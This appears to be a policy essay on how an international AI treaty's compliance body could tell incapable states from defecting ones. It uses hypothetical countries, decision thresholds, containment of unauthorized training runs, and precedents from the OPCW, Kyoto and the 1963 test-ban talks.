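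The draft's rule about purpose works against Hostland. Under Article II, the parties assume that any unauthorized run above the limits aims to create superintelligence. Article XII then allows protective actions against "a State or other actor" on credible evidence of such an aim. Hostland's customer would qualify as an actor, so another government could attack the data centers even if no one had found that Hostland's ministers knew about the run. Hostland's best protection is the requirement that the action be necessary. An attack would be unnecessary if a letter to the cabinet would get the customer's accounts suspended. A government that found a run itself would have to report and halt it, and doing so would also let Hostland show good faith.

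### Help for weak states in the draft

Article XI doesn't list assistance among its responses, but the list isn't exhaustive, and the Technical Body can recommend other ways to resolve a dispute. Other parts of the draft do provide for help. Scher and colleagues would encourage states to join by offering them security and access to AI infrastructure. Their appendix on finding chips lets a government bring in outside assistance, and under Article IX the parties, especially the United States and China, are to assist in verifying the limits on AI research. An early stage of their plan would pool resources so that countries could benefit from AI without paying for separate national programs. Only members of the Executive Council would pay for the regular budget, so Hostland would not have to contribute.

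The coalition would also do some of Hostland's monitoring. Large data centers would have continuous on-site verification, possibly with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras. If a run in one of them went unnoticed, the coalition's own monitoring would have failed, and it would be hard to blame only the three ministry officials.

Even so, no article creates a fund, gives a weak state a right to training or more time, or requires the Council to consider a state's capacity before choosing a response. Hostland would have to ask for help and hope that somebody agreed. Drafters could fix much of this by adding staff, training and a later deadline to the responses in Article XI, though they would also need to say who would pay.

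### When the accused is also a judge

The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and makes new decisions only by consensus. Either country could therefore block a challenge inspection on its own or an ally's territory, or a finding against itself or an ally. Each can also veto the Technical Body's decisions. MIRI describes the Council as a possible "neutral arbitrator". It might be neutral in a dispute between Hostland and a neighbour, but not if Northland were one of its two members.

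The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule for inspections. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it, so a suspected state can't block one alone. The OPCW's members also suspended Syria's voting rights by a two-thirds vote, despite Russia's opposition.

Taking away the accused state's vote would not work on a council of two, because its main rival would be the only judge left. The draft allows the Council to add members. On a council of seven, for instance, four of the six members not accused could decide. Washington and Beijing would probably refuse to give other governments that power over them, and Scher and colleagues defend the small Council on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI.

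Because the United States and China distrust each other, the proposed agreement would have each verify the other's compliance independently. Both would use their own intelligence agencies, and the Technical Body would have to give them everything it collected, unfiltered. Either country could then conclude, without the other's consent, that the other had cheated, and could respond on its own. Article XII doesn't require the Council to approve a protective action beforehand, and the other parties promise not to retaliate against a justified one. The Council reviews the action afterwards, but the country that took it could presumably block a finding that it had gone too far.

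Each power would also have a milder way to put pressure on the other. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors. If China suspected a secret run on an American base, its inspectors could stop approving runs in America's declared data centers. This would penalize cheating, though it wouldn't end the secret run, and America couldn't use its Council veto to stop the inspectors.

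Independent verification is a reasonable way to establish whether a breach occurred, but a poor way to find out why. A rival's intelligence agency may be able to show that Northland has 30,000 chips on a base. But the agency is likely to start with a strong suspicion that Northland cheats, so it would be slow to believe that an army unit had acted without the cabinet's knowledge, even if that were true. The draft also allows foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities, so evidence about a military site might come mostly from the rival's spies. If the two powers drew opposite conclusions from the same evidence, nobody could settle the matter, and other governments would have to decide which of them to believe.

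Trager and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having members enforce certification through their own trade laws, so that losing a certificate would restrict a state's trade without another vote. But somebody would still have to withdraw the certificate. Trager and colleagues admit that powerful states have divergent interests here, and suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, which would then help to judge themselves. One remedy would be to let certificates expire unless the board renewed them, so that Northland couldn't keep its certificate just by blocking a decision. But under a consensus rule, a hostile member could then block the renewal of an innocent state's certificate.

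### Three procedures

The drafters of an AI agreement could organize the diagnosis in at least three ways. They could put every case through the same series of escalating responses, use two procedures depending on which obligation the state broke, or have a technical panel report on whether the state was able to comply and what it knew before a political body chose the response.

| | One ladder | Two tracks | Panel, then political body |
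|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts a case | A member, the secretariat or the state itself | The same, after which an official picks the track from a list of duties | The same, if there is some evidence of a breach |
| Who has to prove what | The accuser shows that something needs explaining; the state shows that it has done each task | For enforcement, the secretariat proves the breach but not the motive; for assistance, the state shows what it needs and what it has done | The panel establishes the breach and what officials knew; the state shows what it lacked |
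| What the accused may answer | Anything, including a lack of means | For enforcement, that the facts or the choice of track are wrong; for assistance, that it needs other help or more time | Anything it can document, including comments on the panel's draft |
| How the response changes | A missed task moves the case up, and finishing the tasks ends it | An event named in the agreement moves the case to the other track | The political body can change it after a new report |

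Suppose there is a single ladder of responses with five steps: a request for an explanation, an offer of help with dated tasks, a public finding, a ban on chip imports, and wider sanctions. The compliance body sends Hostland the numbers of the two suspicious accounts. The cabinet suspends them the next day and explains that it has no customer-identification law. Hostland moves to the second step, accepts the trainers and never reaches the third. If the president is instead protecting the customer, the ministry misses the date for preserving the records, and the case moves up to a public finding without anyone having to prove that he is corrupt.

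Northland's case also begins with a request for an explanation. Northland replies on time that the army has put the chips in storage. It then accepts help for its declared data centers and completes every task there, but none of the tasks affects the base. The ladder works only if the tasks concern the suspected breach, so Northland's first task should be to show inspectors the stored chips. The body could also skip the offer of help when the evidence points to a government site, but it would need a rule on what counts as one, which is the main difficulty with two tracks.

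Suppose a version of Kyoto's system sent runs in government facilities to enforcement and runs in private facilities to assistance. Hostland would get its trainers with little argument, whether or not its president was complicit. Northland would go straight to enforcement, where it couldn't plead incapacity. Its only defenses would be that there was no run, that the run had been declared, or that the site belonged to a private contractor. A state that claims private ownership should have to prove it, because the state has the contracts and the compliance body doesn't.

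Unlike Kyoto's rules, an AI agreement should let cases move in both directions between the assistance and enforcement tracks. A state on the assistance track might move to enforcement if, within three days of a specific tip, it had not ordered a data center to preserve records. That rule would catch the president without an inquiry into his shareholdings. A state on the enforcement track might move to assistance if its cabinet had stopped the run as soon as it found out, and the remaining problem was weak control over its agencies.

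Before the political decision, a panel of engineers, auditors and lawyers, none of them from the accused state or the accuser, would report whether the run took place, who carried it out, which legal powers and staff the state had, what officials knew on each date, and what they did next. The panel would leave it to the political body to decide whether the breach was deliberate and to choose between assistance, pressure and a mixture of the two.

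The burden of proof should depend on who can get the evidence. A government can hardly prove that none of its officials knew about a run, so the panel should have to show that some did, perhaps on the "reasonable grounds" standard that the OPCW's investigators used in Syria. The government has its own budgets, staff lists and laws, so it should have to show what it lacked. If it refuses to produce them, the panel could assume that it had the usual means of a state with its income and industry.

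In Hostland, the panel would find that the state had no law and only three officials, showed no sign of knowing about the problem before the letter, and acted the day after it. The political body would have an easy choice. In the case of the complicit president, the panel would report the same shortage of staff, followed by three weeks in which nobody preserved the records. Because the panel reports separately on ability and knowledge, the political body could respond to both problems by sending trainers and penalizing the president for the delay.

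Northland might not let the panel in to inspect. The panel could still report that 30,000 chips had gone to an army supplier, that Northland had ample laws and staff, and that the government had refused a narrow inspection. It probably couldn't establish what the ministers knew. If Northland had a veto on the political body, there would be no collective response.

The report would still be useful if the panel could publish it without a vote. Governments that sell chips could refuse licences based on it, and those that doubted the rival power's intelligence reports would have another source. Scher and colleagues' Technical Body might not be independent enough to do this, because the Council appoints and can recall its head. The treaty would need to specify the panel's right to publish, its budget and its members' terms.

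A combination would probably work best. Breaches in government facilities could go directly to enforcement, and the panel could handle breaches in private facilities and any dispute over who owns a site.

The accused state's right to reject panelists would need a limit, as would its right to reject experts sent to help it. Governments could agree in advance on a list of 30 experts and let each side reject up to five. The secretariat could then draw the panel by lot from the 20 or more who remain.

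## Choosing a response while the diagnosis is uncertain

Even a good panel would often give the political body a probability instead of a definite answer. If the evidence makes it 60% likely that a state broke the agreement on purpose, the body could still mistakenly put pressure on a state that couldn't comply, or help one that didn't intend to comply. Which mistake it should risk depends on how much harm each would do.

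### The costs of the two errors

Let *p* be the probability of deliberate defection, *A* the cost of pressing an incapable state, and *B* the cost of helping a defecting one. Assume for now that the right response costs nothing. Pressure then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A*, and assistance has an expected cost of *pB*. Pressure is the better choice if *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*A*, which means that

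*p* > *A*/(*A* + *B*).

If *A* is 10 and *B* is 90, the threshold is 0.1. If the values are swapped, it is 0.9. With the same evidence and a probability of 0.6, the body should therefore apply pressure if helping a defector is the worse mistake, but send help if pressuring a weak state is worse.

In Hostland's case, *A* would include Hostland losing inspectors it could no longer afford and other weak states no longer reporting their own failures. *B* would include the harm the finished model might do and the time a defector gains before trainers arrive. *B* is small for a late chip register and large for an undeclared run far above the limit, so the body could reasonably require stronger proof of bad faith for the register than for the run.

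The downsides also depend on the kind of pressure. In the table, which uses invented values, *B* is the harm each measure would prevent if the state were defecting.

| Measure | *A* | *B* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra inspections | 1 | 30 | 0.03 |
| Ban on chip imports | 10 | 40 | 0.20 |
| Wide trade sanctions | 60 | 60 | 0.50 |
| Attack on the data center | 900 | 90 | 0.91 |

Harsher measures avert more harm, but the damage they do to an innocent state grows faster, so they need better evidence unless *B* is enormous. Scher and colleagues, whose draft treaty allows attacks based on "credible evidence", argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. If *B* were 90,000, the threshold for an attack would fall to about 0.01. The draft calls for other steps first, such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, but waives them in emergencies.

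### The objection to a low threshold

A threshold of 0.1 is below the starting probability of 0.2 in the earlier example of updating on evidence. The body would therefore apply pressure after every breach of that kind, before anyone had looked at the evidence. If it pressed many states that were each 10% likely to be defecting, about nine in ten would be unable to comply.

A low threshold also makes it easy to manufacture suspicion. If the probability starts at 0.05, one sign with a likelihood ratio of just over 2 can raise it above 0.1. A neighbor that wanted Hostland's data-center business could probably supply that sign by leaking a misleading photograph. It would need evidence with a combined ratio of more than 171 to raise the probability above 0.9.

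Honest governments might leave the agreement, or never join, if they risk being penalized wrongly. A member with a 5% chance each year of wrongly suffering a penalty of 100 loses an average of 5 a year, even if it does everything it can to comply. A small state that gains only 4 a year from the agreement would be better off outside it.

The formula can account for all these losses by including them in *A*. If wrongful pressure would lead several weak states to leave, *A* might be 60 instead of 10, and the threshold would rise from 0.1 to 0.4. In practice, though, a political body facing an alarming case may ignore harm that will appear only years later, and the accused state's rivals have a reason to exaggerate *B*. Members could limit both problems by agreeing on a threshold for each measure before any case arises. They could also require at least two signs from independent sources before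 imposing anything as serious as sanctions.

### Three inspections or seven

Experts can help estimate *p*, but they can't tell governments how to value the two errors. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted inspectors to visit some of the suspicious sites. According to TIME's *world test ban chronology*, the Americans suggested 20 inspections a year in 1960 and the Soviets proposed three. By December 1962 the American figure was eight to ten, according to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963). In February 1963 the Americans wanted seven, and the Soviets would accept two or three.

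American officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. At a White House meeting that month, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara accepted an estimate of about 60 suspicious events a year. He thought six inspections, or eight to ten, would make a significant secret test sufficiently unlikely. CIA Director John McCone disagreed in a paper attached to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). He believed the Soviets could spread a useful series of tests over several locations without being detected.

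Suppose that five of the 60 events were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random. They would have a 23% chance of visiting at least one test site with three inspections, 47% with seven, and 88% with 20. Real inspectors would do better, because they would choose the most suspicious events. But seismology could not establish whether a 47% chance was enough.

The answer depended on what each government feared. Khrushchev regarded more than three inspections as tantamount to spying, and told Kennedy he had conceded even three only for the sake of an agreement. Moscow therefore saw harm in an inspection that found only an earthquake. Washington worried more about missing a test, and about the senators who would have to approve the treaty. In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap reflected "two different lines of reasoning" (State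 Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963)).

Bargaining also influenced the figures. The American delegate in Geneva said that his government had offered seven as a "forward move" toward the Soviet position, according to the United Nations record. Two days after the April letter, McNamara told colleagues that a test ban was in the country's interest, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed it. He also said that publicity had hardened opposition in Congress, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). An article in War on the Rocks concludes that three and seven were both political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, and recommends the episode to anyone designing limits on AI.

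Kennedy and Macmillan suggested replacing the annual figure with a total for several years, which each side could use flexibly. A newspaper report from that spring, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, cites unnamed sources for an offer of 30 inspections over seven years. The proposal failed. In July, Khrushchev withdrew his consent to any inspections, and the two sides settled for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. Underground tests, the only kind that had required inspectors, remained legal.

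Better instruments later reduced the uncertainty. A 1973 statement in the Congressional Record argued that on-site inspections added very little, because seismologists could by then reliably identify explosions of a few kilotons. It also argued that smaller secret tests would hardly affect security, which is again a judgment about how much harm an error would do.

Drafters of an AI agreement would face the same kind of choice. The treaty by Scher and colleagues allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, and they describe many of their figures as best guesses. A government that feared spies would probably want fewer inspections, and one that feared a hidden training run would probably want more, even if both accepted the same estimate of how many hidden sites inspectors would miss.

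### Training time and procedural time

Waiting for better evidence would reduce both errors, but a training run continues while the body waits. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which their treaty starts to monitor runs. Those chips would take two years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP, but 1,000 chips would reach it in about 12 days.

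These estimates assume a number format about twice as fast as the one used to calculate Hostland's run, and chips working at 50% of full speed instead of 40%. At Hostland's slower rate, 1,000 chips would take about 29 days, which is still much shorter than most procedures a compliance body might copy.

| Step | Time | Runs of 10²⁴ FLOP that 1,000 chips could finish, at 12 days each |
|---|---|---|
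| Explanation and site access under the draft treaty | At least 6 days | Half of one |
| Kyoto's suspension of Greece | 108 days | 9 |
| FATF's usual observation period | 12 months | 30 |
| New law and trained inspectors in Hostland | 2 years (assumed) | 61 |

The six days (five for the explanation and one for access) do not include the time the Executive Council would need to approve an inspection. A site with 10,000 chips would pass the banned level on the second day, before the explanation was due.

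Assistance is slower still, and it can only be sped up so much, because a parliament has to pass the law and people have to learn the work. If the body sends trainers to a state while a run is under way, the run will probably finish before they accomplish anything, even if the state welcomes them. Assistance would therefore do almost as little about that run in an incapable state as in a defecting one.

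### Containment before blame

A prohibited run is equally dangerous whether the host government ordered it or did not know about it. The body could therefore stop or monitor the computing first, then diagnose the cause, and only then choose between aid and pressure. The first step is *containment*, meaning temporary measures that keep a suspected run from continuing unobserved, without deciding who is to blame.

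Containment depends instead on the probability that a prohibited run is under way. The motive for the run doesn't matter yet. If stopping a lawful job by mistake does 2 units of harm and letting a prohibited run finish does 90, then by the same reasoning as before, the body should act once this probability exceeds 2/92, or about 0.02.

Wrongly halting a training run can cost little because engineers regularly save copies of a model during training. A customer who turns out to be innocent can resume from the last copy and has mainly lost time. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 30,000 chips for two weeks costs about $20 million. Members could agree to refund this, since it is a lot of money for a small state but little for a group of governments worried about a dangerous model.

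Containment also protects weak states from hasty pressure. Once the run has stopped, helping a defector by mistake does much less harm, because the defector can't use the extra time to finish the model. If *B* falls from 90 to 10 while *A* stays at 10, the threshold for pressure rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so the body needs much stronger evidence before it penalizes anyone. It can then take three months to study budgets and interview officials.

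The draft by Scher and colleagues contains parts of this approach. It requires a government to halt an illegal run, which may then resume only with the Technical Body's approval. The Technical Body can also order a pause in a monitored run if the model shows worrying abilities or behavior. Neither rule requires a finding of bad faith. While inspectors wait to enter a suspected site, officials from a member state may watch it and search the people and vehicles leaving it.

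For now, containment would need people in the building or cooperation from whoever runs it. Controls built into the chips might eventually let inspectors check or restrict the chips' use remotely. Scher and colleagues think that controls that can resist a capable government are two to five years away, and that fitting them to existing chips would take more time.

The nuclear test-ban talks offer some evidence on pausing an activity before the details of an agreement are settled. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) notes that the moratorium held for nearly three years, despite uncertainty about how to verify a treaty. But the governments had hurried through many tests in the months before it began. American officials later suspected secret Soviet tests, and the Soviet Union openly resumed testing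 in 1961. A pause without inspectors can last for some time, but it gives little assurance. An AI body should ask for containment to start immediately, so that nobody has months to finish a training run first, and put monitors in place at once.

Containment could become a form of punishment. A rival might allege one run after another to keep a competitor's chips idle, and the low threshold would make this easier. Each order should therefore name the accounts or machines it covers and expire after perhaps 14 days unless an independent panel renews it. Mistaken orders also do more harm when repeated, so the body should demand better evidence for a third order against the same data center than for the first.

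### Containment in Hostland and Northland

Suppose the compliance body's letter reaches Hostland on day 40 of the run. The cabinet orders both data centers to suspend the customer's accounts and preserve the records, and they do so the next day. By then the customer has used about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the invented agreement's limit. The hospitals and banks that rent other machines in the same buildings can keep working. With the run stopped, the panel can take its time over the diagnosis, and the trainers can still be useful if they arrive months later.

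The complicit president would find this harder to evade than an offer of training, because he would lose the business he was protecting if he let the data centers suspend the accounts, and he couldn't blame a refusal on a shortage of staff. The data centers' foreign owners could also suspend the accounts themselves, particularly if their home governments told them to, so containment might succeed even without his cooperation.

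The body could ask Northland's government to switch off the 30,000 chips on the army base and let other members check from outside. A site drawing 30 megawatts gives off a lot of heat, so satellites with thermal cameras might show whether it had cooled. Inspectors wouldn't have to enter, so military secrecy would be a weak reason to refuse. If the army had started the run without the cabinet's knowledge, the cabinet could use the request to stop it.

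Suppose instead that the cabinet refuses. The agreement could make this refusal a breach in itself, just as it could make refusing inspectors a breach. The body could then apply pressure without proving who had approved the run. Members could stop selling chips and spare parts to Northland and withhold approval for its other large runs. These measures might persuade a government that wanted the model only moderately. They wouldn't stop the run from continuing on the chips Northland already had, and it would pass the limit on about day 96.

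The threshold formula also needs a correction here, because pressuring a major power harms the other members even when it is guilty. If Northland's retaliation would do them harm *R*, pressure is worthwhile only if *p*(*B* − *R*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*. With *A* at 10, *B* at 90 and *R* at 60, the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.25. If *R* is greater than *B*, pressure is never the better choice, even when everyone is certain that Northland is defecting. Members would then have to look for forms of pressure that provoke less retaliation, keep watching the base, and prepare their own defenses for when the model is finished.
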